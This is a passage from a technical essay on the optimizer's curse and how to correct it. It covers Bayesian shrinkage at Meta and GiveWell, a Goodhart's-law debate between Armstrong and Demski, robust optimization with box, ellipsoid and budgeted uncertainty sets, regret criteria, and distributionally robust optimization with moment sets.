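For example, suppose 99% of options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. All standard errors are 1. The true values have an overall variance of 1.99, so a normal prior with that variance multiplies every estimate by 1.99/2.99 = 0.67. This shrinks an estimate of 10 to 6.7, which is too much. An ordinary option would almost never produce a 10, so the option almost certainly belongs to the rare group, and its correct posterior mean is 9.9. The same prior shrinks an estimate of 2 too little, to 1.3 when the correct posterior mean is 1.0.

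One answer is to use a prior whose shape is closer to the truth. In genetics, researchers test huge numbers of variants and report the few that pass a strict threshold, so the reported effects tend to shrink in follow-up studies. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2009), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies*, used a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts some probability on an effect of exactly zero and spreads the rest over a range of nonzero effects. This allows for the possibility that a moderately significant result is pure chance, while leaving most of the estimate for a very strong variant intact. They also averaged the results over several such priors to depend less on any one.

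Meta runs thousands of experiments at a time and wanted a correction with a simple formula. Mudd and colleagues developed Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, which uses the usual normal model but gives each experiment its own prior variance λτ<sup>2</sup>. The global part τ<sup>2</sup> is the same for all experiments, while the local part λ follows an inverse-gamma distribution, which is concentrated on small values but allows occasional large ones. With the settings they chose, the overall prior for an effect is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

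A full analysis would average over λ. To save computing, they fix it at a single value:

1. Estimate τ<sup>2</sup> from past experiments, as the value that makes their results most probable.
2. For a new estimate V, set λ = (V<sup>2</sup> + τ<sup>2</sup>)/(4τ<sup>2</sup>), the most probable value of λ if V were the true effect.
3. Shrink V toward zero with the factor λτ<sup>2</sup>/(λτ<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>).

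Global shrinkage is the same calculation with λ fixed at 1. The table compares the two when τ and s are both 1.

| Estimate | After global shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Global shrinkage subtracts more from larger estimates. The hybrid method subtracts 4s<sup>2</sup>V/(V<sup>2</sup> + τ<sup>2</sup> + 4s<sup>2</sup>) from a positive estimate V, and this amount approaches zero when V is very large. The hybrid method shrinks small estimates more than global shrinkage does.

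The shortcut in step 2 uses each estimate to set its own prior variance, so a lucky result weakens its own correction, and the proof of zero disappointment no longer applies exactly. Simulations by Mudd and colleagues support this. When true effects followed the normal prior, global shrinkage was unbiased and no other method did better. The hybrid method's errors grew as the experiments became noisier, though more slowly than those of the raw estimates.

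With heavy-tailed effects, the ranking reversed. In the most extreme cases, global shrinkage did worse than no correction, while the hybrid method beat the raw estimates throughout. The hybrid method also held up better when the prior mean was too low.

In a third set of simulations, launches had to pass on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. If the two were strongly correlated, global shrinkage cut the estimates too far. The hybrid method had less bias but a larger mean squared error, and its intervals were wider than they needed to be.

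Meta had also repeated 167 experiments on new users. Mudd and colleagues compared each corrected estimate with the result of the repeat.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error × 1000 |
|---|---|
| Face value | 1.280 |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Global shrinkage reduced the error by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. The repeats have their own sampling errors, which no method can predict, so the improvement measured against the true effects is probably larger. Global shrinkage pulled the winners down too far, which suggests that effects at Meta have heavy tails. These results are good evidence that shrinkage works for a company with a long record of similar experiments, but weaker evidence that it works for decisions without such a record.

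### How much a wrong prior matters

The guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the true values follow the analyst's prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people tend to express their ignorance by using priors that are too wide, which leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

The choice can be sensitive to the prior. In the three-project example, A has the highest posterior mean only if the prior standard deviation is below about 3.7. B is best between 3.7 and 8.9, and C is best above 8.9. Raising the prior mean from 8 to 9 would also put B ahead of A.

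The consequences are less serious than this suggests, because the choice changes when the options are nearly equal. Suppose again that the investor faces many sets of three such projects and that the true standard deviation is 3.

| Standard deviation the investor assumes | Average modeled value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.03 | 9.65 |
| 3 (correct) | 9.69 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 10.72 | 9.60 |
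| No shrinkage | 12.97 | 9.36 |

A rough prior is far better than none here, provided its center and shape are about right. A prior twice as wide as it should be still removes about 70% of the disappointment. One that is half as wide as it should be makes the forecast too pessimistic but hardly harms the choice.

To test a prior against data, Mudd and colleagues recommend simulating new results from the fitted model and checking whether the actual results look unusual in comparison. If the model almost never produces results as extreme as the largest observed, its tails are too thin.

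### Does Bayes beat Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. AI safety researchers distinguish several forms. "Regressional" Goodhart is essentially the optimizer's curse. In "extremal" Goodhart, optimization leads to cases so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal. In "adversarial" Goodhart, someone else exploits the measure.

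Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI system could avoid the problem by representing its uncertainty about human values and maximizing expected value over all possibilities. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves at least the regressional form of the problem, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

Demski's main objection is that the proof of zero disappointment averages over the analyst's own prior, so it shows only that the analyst does not expect to be disappointed. An analyst with a bad prior can keep making estimates that are predictably too high, even after updating on each one that turned out too high. Demski instead asks for calibrated estimates, which nobody could improve by systematically moving them up or down according to their size. Bayesian methods guarantee calibration only under "realizability", the assumption that one of the hypotheses in the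 prior is true. Demski considers this assumption unrealistic because the world is more complicated than any model inside it.

Calibration has limits too. It comes from experience, and a strong optimizer looks for extreme options of a kind nobody has tried.

Demski also argues that including the truth among the hypotheses may not be enough. Suppose three possible accounts of human values have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first is correct. Plan X scores 0 on the first account and 10 on the other two, for an expected score of 6. Plan Y scores 10 on the first and 3 on the others, for an expected score of 5.8. The system picks X, even though it scores 0 on the correct account. In the worst case, the true account is guaranteed some influence only if its probability is above one half. Demski expects the outcome to be better in practice, because plausible accounts of human values tend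 to agree on a lot.

In a reply below the essay, Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary but said it was attainable. Armstrong's approach defines human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so a large enough set of hypotheses includes the right answer by construction. The system needs values that let it recognize a problem when one arises, but it doesn't have to foresee every future problem.

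Armstrong also replied that the one-half threshold applies only if value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If people lose a great deal when any one essential thing is missing, a plan that sacrifices one of these things will get a very low score. In the example above, if plan X scored −100 on the first account instead of 0, its expected score would be −34 and the system would reject it.

Demski agreed that such information helps but doubted that it fully solves the problem. He saw a case for limiting optimization by choosing partly at random, as a quantilizer does.

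The two agree more than the essay's title suggests. Both accept that the result depends on the prior, and Armstrong's last point is itself prior knowledge that somebody has to supply. In the ordinary optimizer's curse, with many similar options and a record of past results, an analyst can check calibration and fit the prior to data. Neither is possible for a powerful system that searches among plans unlike anything in its experience.

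### When there are no data for a prior

Shrinkage is hard to apply to charity evaluation. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Christian Smith, who used to run the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that shrinkage may work very well for organizations with plenty of data on both their estimates and the results. But most charitable programs have no rigorously measured results, and many causes are new.

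The essay borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. A wrong-way reduction replaces a hard problem with a neat procedure that depends on something people usually lack, in this case a well-founded prior. People without one often treat all outcomes as equally probable. Christian Smith replies that ignorance is not a probability distribution. One atheist may put the probability that a god exists at 10% and another at 0.001%. Neither could defend the number, yet a calculation would give very different results depending on which one it used.

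Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, suggested relying on an intuitive prior without writing it down. Christian Smith objects that anyone who really has a prior could draw it and do the calculation, and that what Karnofsky describes is ordinary critical thinking.

But taking the estimates at face value also assumes a prior. It gives the same ranking as an infinitely wide prior, under which a charity is as likely to save a billion lives per dollar as one life per thousand dollars. Almost any rough prior is more believable. Informal judgment is also subject to the curse because, as titotal points out, gut feelings have errors too, and ranking options by them selects for those errors. An analyst who cannot defend a single prior can still try several and see whether the choice changes. In the three-project example, this would show that the case for A over B is weak and the case for either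 over C is fairly strong.

GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment to its final cost-effectiveness figures, for reasons it gave in December 2023 in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Its staff adjust the inputs instead. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%, a result that nobody had replicated and that seemed too large given the small effects on schooling. GiveWell multiplies that estimate by 0.13. It multiplies the results of vitamin A supplement trials by 0.74, and takes the well-supported results on seasonal malaria medicine roughly at face value.

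These multipliers work like shrinkage factors with a prior mean of zero. Under the normal model, a factor of 0.13 means the error is about 2.6 times as large as the spread of plausible effects. GiveWell's researchers set the multipliers by judgment rather than deriving them this way. They say they have a better sense of what is plausible for an effect on income than for the cost-effectiveness of a whole program.

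GiveWell was responding in part to Noah Haber, who had proposed simulating the uncertainty in each model and ranking programs by a low percentile of the simulated results, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied that its inputs already reflect its skepticism, so this would penalize uncertain programs twice. Even if the inputs had not been adjusted, a percentile would be a poor substitute for shrinkage. In the three-project example, A also ranks first by the 20th percentiles implied by the raw estimates, but C would overtake it with an estimate of 15.9, while shrinking toward the prior would require 22.6.

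Adjusting inputs works only if staff adjust every input that needs it, and GiveWell found some that its staff had missed. To account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, it had averaged very noisy test results for each country. This lowered the estimated value of bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. GiveWell concluded that the difference was mostly noise and that money may have gone to the wrong places. The remedy it had in mind was shrinkage, pulling each country's figure toward a regional average.

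*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues that an explicit Bayesian adjustment might change how New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families small sums to have their children vaccinated, ranks among GiveWell's top charities. titotal worries that GiveWell judges each program in isolation and ignores its own selection among them. By Dawid's argument, ignoring selection is harmless if every adjusted figure is a true posterior mean. The worry is justified to the extent that the adjusted figures differ from true posterior means, and GiveWell says it cannot check its adjustments directly because it rarely observes the true values.

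It has begun to compare forecasts with results after the fact. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes four such reviews:

- A grant to New Incentives prevented about 8,000 deaths instead of the predicted 4,000, mainly because the program cost half as much per child as expected.
- Chlorine dispensers for drinking water had only about a third of the expected users.
- A distribution of malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo did about as well as predicted or slightly better.
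- A program to supply Tanzanian clinics with a pneumonia drug was about as cost-effective as predicted.

If the optimizer's curse still badly inflated GiveWell's estimates, most of these four grants should have disappointed, but only one did. Four grants are too few to be conclusive, though, and luck also helped, since a fall in Nigeria's currency made New Incentives cheaper than it would otherwise have been. The reviews also rely on a model to estimate the number of deaths prevented, so an error in the model can affect both the forecast and the review.

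## Guarding against the worst case inside an uncertainty set

Robust optimization needs no prior, only an uncertainty set, the set of parameter values over which the decision should have the best worst case. In the three-project example, let r stand for the three true returns, x for the division of the budget and U for the uncertainty set. The investor then solves

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>r in U</sub> (r<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub>x<sub>B</sub> + r<sub>C</sub>x<sub>C</sub>).

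Robust optimization treats all values inside the set equally, however unlikely some of them are, and excludes values outside it. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of set.

### The procedure

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, describe the work as a loop:

1. Solve the nominal problem.
2. List the uncertain parameters and choose a shape and size for the set.
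3. Test the nominal solution in simulations, and stop if it holds up well enough.
4. Identify the decisions that can wait until some of the uncertainty has gone.
5. Rewrite the worst-case problem in a form that a solver can handle, and solve it.
6. Test the robust solution. If it is too cautious, return to step 2 or step 4.

The analyst can choose the size of the uncertainty set by judgment, from assumptions about the errors, or with conformal prediction. Letting later decisions depend on data that arrives before they are made can avoid a lot of unnecessary caution. For example, a factory doesn't have to fix next month's output today, so the analyst can let that output depend on this month's sales, usually through a linear rule.

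### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a truck can carry a total weight b. Item i weighs a<sub>i</sub> according to the records, but its true weight is a<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>, where d<sub>i</sub> is the largest likely error and u<sub>i</sub> is unknown. If x<sub>i</sub> is the quantity loaded, the plan has to satisfy

Σ a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + Σ d<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> ≤ b

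for every u in the uncertainty set. The planner therefore keeps some capacity in reserve, equal to the largest value that the second sum can take. This reserve depends on the shape of the set.

| Set | Errors it allows | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Each u<sub>i</sub> between −1 and 1 | Σ d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> |
| Ellipsoid | Σ u<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> ≤ Ω<sup>2</sup> | Ω √(Σ d<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>x<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>) |
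| Budgeted | Each u<sub>i</sub> between −1 and 1, and Σ \|u<sub>i</sub>\| ≤ Γ | Sum of the Γ largest d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> |

The box uncertainty set goes back to A. L. Soyster's 1973 paper, the first on robust optimization. The box protects against every item being as heavy as possible at once, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent.

An ellipsoid leaves out these extreme combinations. With n identical items, the box reserve is proportional to n but the ellipsoid reserve only to √n, like the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors. An ellipsoid can also account for known correlations by tilting toward combinations of errors that tend to occur together. The square root in the ellipsoid reserve makes the problem nonlinear, but modern solvers handle the resulting conic quadratic program efficiently.

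In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets on a portfolio of 150 shares with independent returns. The safest share turns $1 into about $1.15, give or take 2 cents. The most promising share turns it into $1.20 on average, but loses 9% half the time. The nominal solution puts all the money in the most promising share, and the box solution puts it all in the safest. An ellipsoid with Ω = 1.5 spreads the money equally over all 150 shares, which turns $1 into about $1.18 on average, with a standard deviation of under 2 cents. This portfolio never earned less than 11% in 3,600 simulated years.

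Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budgeted set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The budget Γ is the number of coefficients that can reach their worst values at once. A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget of n gives the box. The problem stays linear, which helps a lot when some decisions must be whole numbers.

### Rewriting the worst case by duality

The robust constraint is really an infinite number of constraints, one for each u in the set. Duality replaces them with a short list. For the budgeted set, the reserve is the solution to a small linear problem of its own:

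maximize Σ d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> subject to 0 ≤ u<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1 and Σ u<sub>i</sub> ≤ Γ.

Negative errors only make the load lighter, so the worst case never uses them. Now take any nonnegative numbers z and p<sub>i</sub> with z + p<sub>i</sub> ≥ d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> for every item. Then, for every allowed u,

Σ d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> ≤ Σ (z + p<sub>i</sub>)u<sub>i</sub> ≤ Γz + Σ p<sub>i</sub>.

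The right side is therefore an upper bound on the reserve, and it equals the reserve for the best choice of z and p. If Γ is a whole number, z can be the Γ-th largest d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, and p<sub>i</sub> can be the amount by which d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't. The right side is then the sum of the Γ largest d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, which is the reserve.

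The planner can therefore replace the robust constraint with

Σ a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + Γz + Σ p<sub>i</sub> ≤ b, z + p<sub>i</sub> ≥ d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, z ≥ 0, p<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0,

and let the solver choose z and p along with x. The solver doesn't have to find the smallest possible bound, because any z and p that satisfy these constraints prove that the plan is safe. The new problem has n + 1 extra variables and is still linear.

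When no such reformulation exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend an adversarial approach. The analyst solves the problem for a few scenarios, searches the uncertainty set for a scenario that makes the solution infeasible, adds that scenario to the list and solves again. This often takes only a few rounds.

### What the protection costs

A budget below n leaves some chance of an overloaded truck. Suppose the errors are independent and average zero. Let S be the Γ items with the largest d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, and let m be the smallest of those Γ values. The truck is overloaded only if Σ d<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> exceeds the reserve, and rearranging that condition gives

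Σ<sub>i in S</sub> u<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>i not in S</sub> (d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/m)u<sub>i</sub> > Γ.

So a sum of n independent errors, none with a weight above 1, has to exceed Γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such sums, limits the probability of this to

exp(−Γ<sup>2</sup>/2n).

To keep the probability of violating the constraint below 1%, the budget has to be about 3√n, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. With 200 coefficients the budget is 43, but with 10 it is 9.6, which is almost as conservative as the box. Budgets reduce conservatism most when many small errors can cancel.

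Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a loading problem with 200 items, recorded weights of 20 to 29, errors of up to 10% and a capacity of 4,000. The nominal plan has a value of 5,592. They calculated their table with a sharper bound for symmetric errors, roughly the probability that 200 coin tosses, scored +1 or −1, add up to at least Γ.

| Budget Γ | Bound on probability of overload | Value lost |
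|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 48.1 | 0.04% | 1.98% |
| 200 (box) | 0 | 5.5% |

Cutting the risk to about half a percent lowers the value by 1.54%, and eliminating it lowers the value by more than three times as much. These probabilities assume that the errors in the items' weights are independent. At Γ = 36.8 the reserve is at most 107 units of weight, so a faulty scale that reads every item 3% too light would overload the truck.

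Protection can have little effect on the objective value in other problems too. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. In 13 of them, a 0.01% change in the coefficients that were unlikely to be exact made the nominal solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. The robust solutions had objective values almost as good as those of the nominal solutions.

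Power companies face a larger version of the loading problem, called unit commitment. The operator decides a day ahead which generators to start, before demand is known, and adjusts their output later. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2015) tested a robust model that lets output respond to demand hour by hour, on systems with up to 2,736 connection points. The model had lower operating costs and better reliability than one with a single demand forecast, and it also beat an earlier robust model that treated all the later adjustments as a single stage. Robustness saved money here, which can happen because shortages are expensive and a nominal plan leaves them out.

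Robust optimization can also approximate a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, looked for portfolios of ten assets with a high expected return and a low probability of loss. Solving eight versions exactly took 5.2 hours, while 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. The exact portfolios had a loss probability at most two or three percentage points lower than the robust portfolios based on an ellipsoidal uncertainty set. That advantage disappeared when the researchers altered the return data at random by up to 2%. For each exact portfolio, at least one robust portfolio then did better. The portfolios based on a budgeted uncertainty set, which were the most cautious on the original data, hardly changed.

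### Uncertain objectives and the three-project example

An uncertain objective can be rewritten as an uncertain constraint, since the investor can maximize a number t subject to the constraint that the portfolio returns at least t for every r in the set. But the results need a different reading, because an overloaded truck can't leave the depot, while a project with a disappointing return is still worth something. For an uncertain constraint, the main questions are how often the plan violates it and by how much. For an uncertain objective, Gorissen and colleagues suggest comparing the decision in each simulation with the one that would have been best in hindsight.

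They also warn against measuring the price of robustness as nominal value minus worst-case value when the objective is uncertain. With a box of one standard error, that price is 5, which is C's modeled value of 14 minus A's worst-case return of 9. The subtraction is misleading because it evaluates C at its modeled return and A at its worst case. Under the investor's prior, moving from C to A raises the expected return from 8.74 to 9.80.

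For a box of k standard errors, the worst-case returns are 10 − k for A, 12 − 4k for B and 14 − 8k for C. The worst-case return of any split is a weighted average of these three, so the investor puts everything in the project with the highest worst-case return. That is C for k below 0.5, B for k between 0.5 and 0.67, and A for larger k. If the standard errors were equal, the box would subtract the same amount from each estimate and leave the ranking unchanged, as shrinkage does.

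Like shrinkage, the box method chooses A for any k above 0.67, but k sets the strength of the penalty, and its value is arbitrary. To overtake A, C would need an estimate above 17 if k = 1 and above 24 if k = 2. With shrinkage, the threshold is 22.6, which follows from the prior.

With an ellipsoid, the investor maximizes

10x<sub>A</sub> + 12x<sub>B</sub> + 14x<sub>C</sub> − Ω √(x<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + 16x<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + 64x<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup>).

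At the optimum, a little more money adds the same worst-case value λ in every project that receives any. Write v<sub>i</sub> for the estimates and s<sub>i</sub> for the standard errors. Setting the derivatives equal to λ makes each share proportional to (v<sub>i</sub> − λ)/s<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>, with

(10 − λ)<sup>2</sup> + (12 − λ)<sup>2</sup>/16 + (14 − λ)<sup>2</sup>/64 = Ω<sup>2</sup>.

For Ω = 1 the solution is λ = 9.47, which is also the guaranteed value of the whole portfolio.

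| Method | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Guaranteed value | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 8.74 |
| Box, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.80 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 9.47 | 9.63 |
| Budgeted, errors up to 2 standard errors, Γ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 9.27 | 9.64 |
| Shrinkage | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 9.80 |

The ellipsoid and the budgeted set lead to diversified allocations because they exclude the case where all three projects hit their worst values at once. Diversifying gains little here. Compared with A alone, the ellipsoid's split lowers the expected return by 0.17 and the posterior standard deviation from 0.95 to 0.87. Even its 5th percentile is slightly lower than A's.

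### What the guarantee covers

A robust guarantee holds whenever the true parameters lie in the set, and it can also hold when they don't. Gorissen and colleagues point out that some analysts overlook this and make their sets far too large. Suppose a constraint contains ten independent, normally distributed parameters and the analyst wants it to hold half the time. A sphere that contains all ten parameters half the time has a radius of about 3.1 standard deviations. A plan that is safe throughout this sphere satisfies the constraint 99.9% of the time, because most parameter values outside the sphere also satisfy it. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (Wang, Van Parys and Stellato, 2026) trains the set on the quality of the resulting decisions instead of aiming for high coverage.

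Smaller sets are safe in the truck example because the planner fixes the load without seeing the errors. The optimizer's curse arises when the errors are already in the estimates the optimizer uses. The ellipsoid with Ω = 1 contains all three true returns only 20% of the time, though a division of the budget fixed in advance would still have an 84% chance of earning at least its guaranteed value. But the investor chooses the division after seeing the estimates, and under the prior the chosen division has a 43% chance of earning less than the guaranteed 9.47.

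A set that contains all the true returns 95% of the time avoids this problem, because its guarantee covers every division at once, including the one the investor picks. Such a set requires Ω = 2.8, which lowers the guaranteed value to 7.56. High coverage is therefore excessive when the errors come after the decision, but useful when the optimizer can select among them.

### How robust solutions fail

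If the uncertainty set is too large, the guarantee becomes worthless. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) argue in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that this problem is common in machine learning. A neural network's predictions may usually be accurate, but the tightest error bound anyone can prove is many times larger than the typical error, so a set based on that bound is too large to be useful. In their example, a company places a service hub to minimize the average squared distance to its customers. If the set allows the customers to be anywhere in a region, the hub goes to the center of the region, regardless of the customer data. An analyst can detect this problem by changing the data substantially and checking whether the decision changes. A guaranteed value far below every simulated result is another sign.

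An uncertainty set that is too large can leave the problem with no solution. This happens easily with uncertain equality constraints, since a fixed plan can rarely satisfy an exact equation for many different coefficients. Gorissen and colleagues advise turning these constraints into inequalities where possible, or letting some variables adjust later.

Missing dependence can have the same effect. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with the constraints

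a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, x<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> = 1,

where x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are nonnegative, a<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> = 2. At least one of the coefficients is always 1 or more, so putting everything on that variable solves the problem. The robust version has no solution. It protects each constraint separately, which amounts to assuming that both coefficients can be 0.5 at once, although they always add up to 2.

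In other problems, ignoring correlation makes the solution too risky. The 150-share portfolio had a standard deviation of under 2 cents per dollar because the returns were independent. If all the shares rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 19 cents. A simulation that draws each return separately would also ignore correlation, so the analyst should test the portfolio on complete historical periods, which preserve the correlations. If losses are much more frequent than the theory allows, the uncertainty set probably omits a shared source of error.

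Even an uncertainty set of reasonable size may have an implausible worst case, such as every supplier failing in the same week that demand peaks. The analyst can find the parameter values that produce the worst result for the chosen decision and show them to someone who knows the business. If that person finds the combination absurd, the analyst can use a budget or an ellipsoid to exclude it.

A robust decision may also be needlessly poor in ordinary conditions, because several decisions often have the same worst-case result and the solver may return any of them. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy from Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis, which is to solve the problem again, maximizing the result in a typical scenario while keeping the worst case as good as before.

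### Minimizing worst-case regret instead

Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic criterion in 1951. The analyst chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case regret, rather than the one with the best worst-case value. Regret is how much better the best decision would have been in hindsight. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) notes that the criterion usually covers only uncertainty in the objective.

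In the three-project example, regret is largest when one project returns the most the box allows and the others return the least. With k = 1, the returns range from 9 to 11 for A, from 8 to 16 for B and from 6 to 22 for C. An investor with everything in A could earn 9 while C returns 22, a regret of 13. The division that minimizes worst-case regret puts 42% in B, 58% in C and nothing in A, which keeps regret to at most 5.8. If the investor had to pick one project, the rule in *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022), which sets the chosen options to their worst values and the rest to their best, would select C for any k up to 2.

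So the regret criterion favors the noisiest estimates, because a wide range includes large gains that the investor might miss. Its division has an expected value of only 9.03 under the prior, against 9.80 for A. The criterion is therefore a poor remedy for the optimizer's curse when the estimates differ in reliability. Kurtz and van Parys show that a regret-minimizing decision can even do worse in the worst case than the nominal solution. Such a decision is also harder to compute. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) notes that regret problems with uncertain objective coefficients are difficult in general, although some special cases have fast solutions.

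The choice of criterion also matters in pricing. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) studies a seller who knows the average and the maximum that buyers will pay, but not the full distribution. The pricing policy with the best worst-case revenue had up to 1.7 times the lowest achievable worst-case regret. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret guaranteed as little as 45% of the best worst-case revenue. A compromise policy came within 8% of the best possible score on both criteria and on a third, the ratio of actual to best possible revenue. When the seller knew the median instead of the average, the best compromise guaranteed only 61% of the best possible score.

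Kurtz and van Parys combine the two ideas to deal with a set of unknown size. For each size, they compare a decision's worst-case result with the best worst-case result any decision could achieve at that size, and they keep the largest of these gaps small. For boxes of up to two standard errors in the three-project example, their method puts a third of the budget in A and two thirds in B. The guaranteed value is then at most 2.67 below the best available for any box in that range, while the gap can reach 4 for A alone and 10 for C alone. The investor doesn't have to pick a single box size, but still has to choose the largest one to consider.

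## Guarding against a wrong probability distribution

Robust optimization ignores how likely each value in its uncertainty set is. Distributionally robust optimization keeps the probabilities but allows for mistakes in them. The analyst specifies an ambiguity set P, a collection of probability distributions that might be the true one, and solves

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>Q in P</sub> E<sub>Q</sub>[f(x, ξ)],

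where f(x, ξ) is the value of decision x when the uncertain quantities turn out to be ξ. If P contains only one distribution, this is ordinary maximization of expected value. If P contains every distribution over some range of outcomes, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimization.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists the optimizer's curse among the problems that motivated the method. If an ambiguity set contains the true distribution 95% of the time, its guarantees hold for every decision at once at least 95% of the time, as with a high-coverage uncertainty set. The guaranteed value of the chosen decision is therefore too high at most 5% of the time.

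Most ambiguity sets belong to one of three families. Moment sets restrict the mean and variance, divergence sets allow the weights on the observed outcomes to change, and Wasserstein balls allow the outcomes themselves to move.

### Moment sets

Herbert Scarf used a moment set in 1958 to decide how much a shop should stock. Suppose the shop buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10. It knows that demand D has mean μ = 100 and standard deviation σ = 30, but nothing else about the distribution. If it orders q units, unmet demand is (D − q)<sup>+</sup>, meaning D − q or zero, whichever is larger. The expected profit is

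10(100 − E[(D − q)<sup>+</sup>]) − 2q.

The worst distribution is the one with the most unmet demand on average. For any positive k,

(D − q + k)<sup>2</sup>/4k ≥ (D − q)<sup>+</sup>,

because the left side is never negative and exceeds D − q by (D − q − k)<sup>2</sup>/4k. The expected value of the left side depends only on the mean and variance. It is smallest when k<sup>2</sup> = σ<sup>2</sup> + (q − μ)<sup>2</sup>, which gives

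E[(D − q)<sup>+</sup>] ≤ ½(√(σ<sup>2</sup> + (q − μ)<sup>2</sup>) − (q − μ)).

With this bound, the best order is 122.5 units, which guarantees an expected profit of 680. In the worst distribution, demand is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2. If demand is normally distributed, the best order is about 125 units, and ordering 122.5 instead lowers expected profit by only 0.05%.

The same argument gives the dual problem for any loss function. The worst-case expected loss equals the lowest expected value among quadratic functions that are at least as large as the loss everywhere.

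Scarf's shop knows the mean and variance exactly, but most analysts have to estimate them. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for this in 2010. With an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

(E[ξ] − μ̂)<sup>T</sup>Σ̂<sup>−1</sup>(E[ξ] − μ̂) ≤ γ<sub>1</sub> and E[(ξ − μ̂)(ξ − μ̂)<sup>T</sup>] ≤ γ<sub>2</sub>Σ̂.

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The second limits the spread around μ̂ in every direction. Delage and Ye show how to choose γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. The dual again looks for a quadratic function above the loss,

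a + b<sup>T</sup>(ξ − μ̂) + (ξ − μ̂)<sup>T</sup>C(ξ − μ̂),

where the part with C is never negative. The worst-case expected loss is the smallest possible value of

a + √γ<sub>1</sub> √(b<sup>T</sup>Σ̂b) + γ<sub>2</sub> Tr(CΣ̂).

Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a moment set always contains some implausible ones. A few months of sales records would rule out a demand that is always either 85 or 160, but the moment set still includes that distribution. Adding conditions on higher moments, such as skewness, would narrow the set, but Kuhn and colleagues note that this generally makes the problem too hard to solve exactly.

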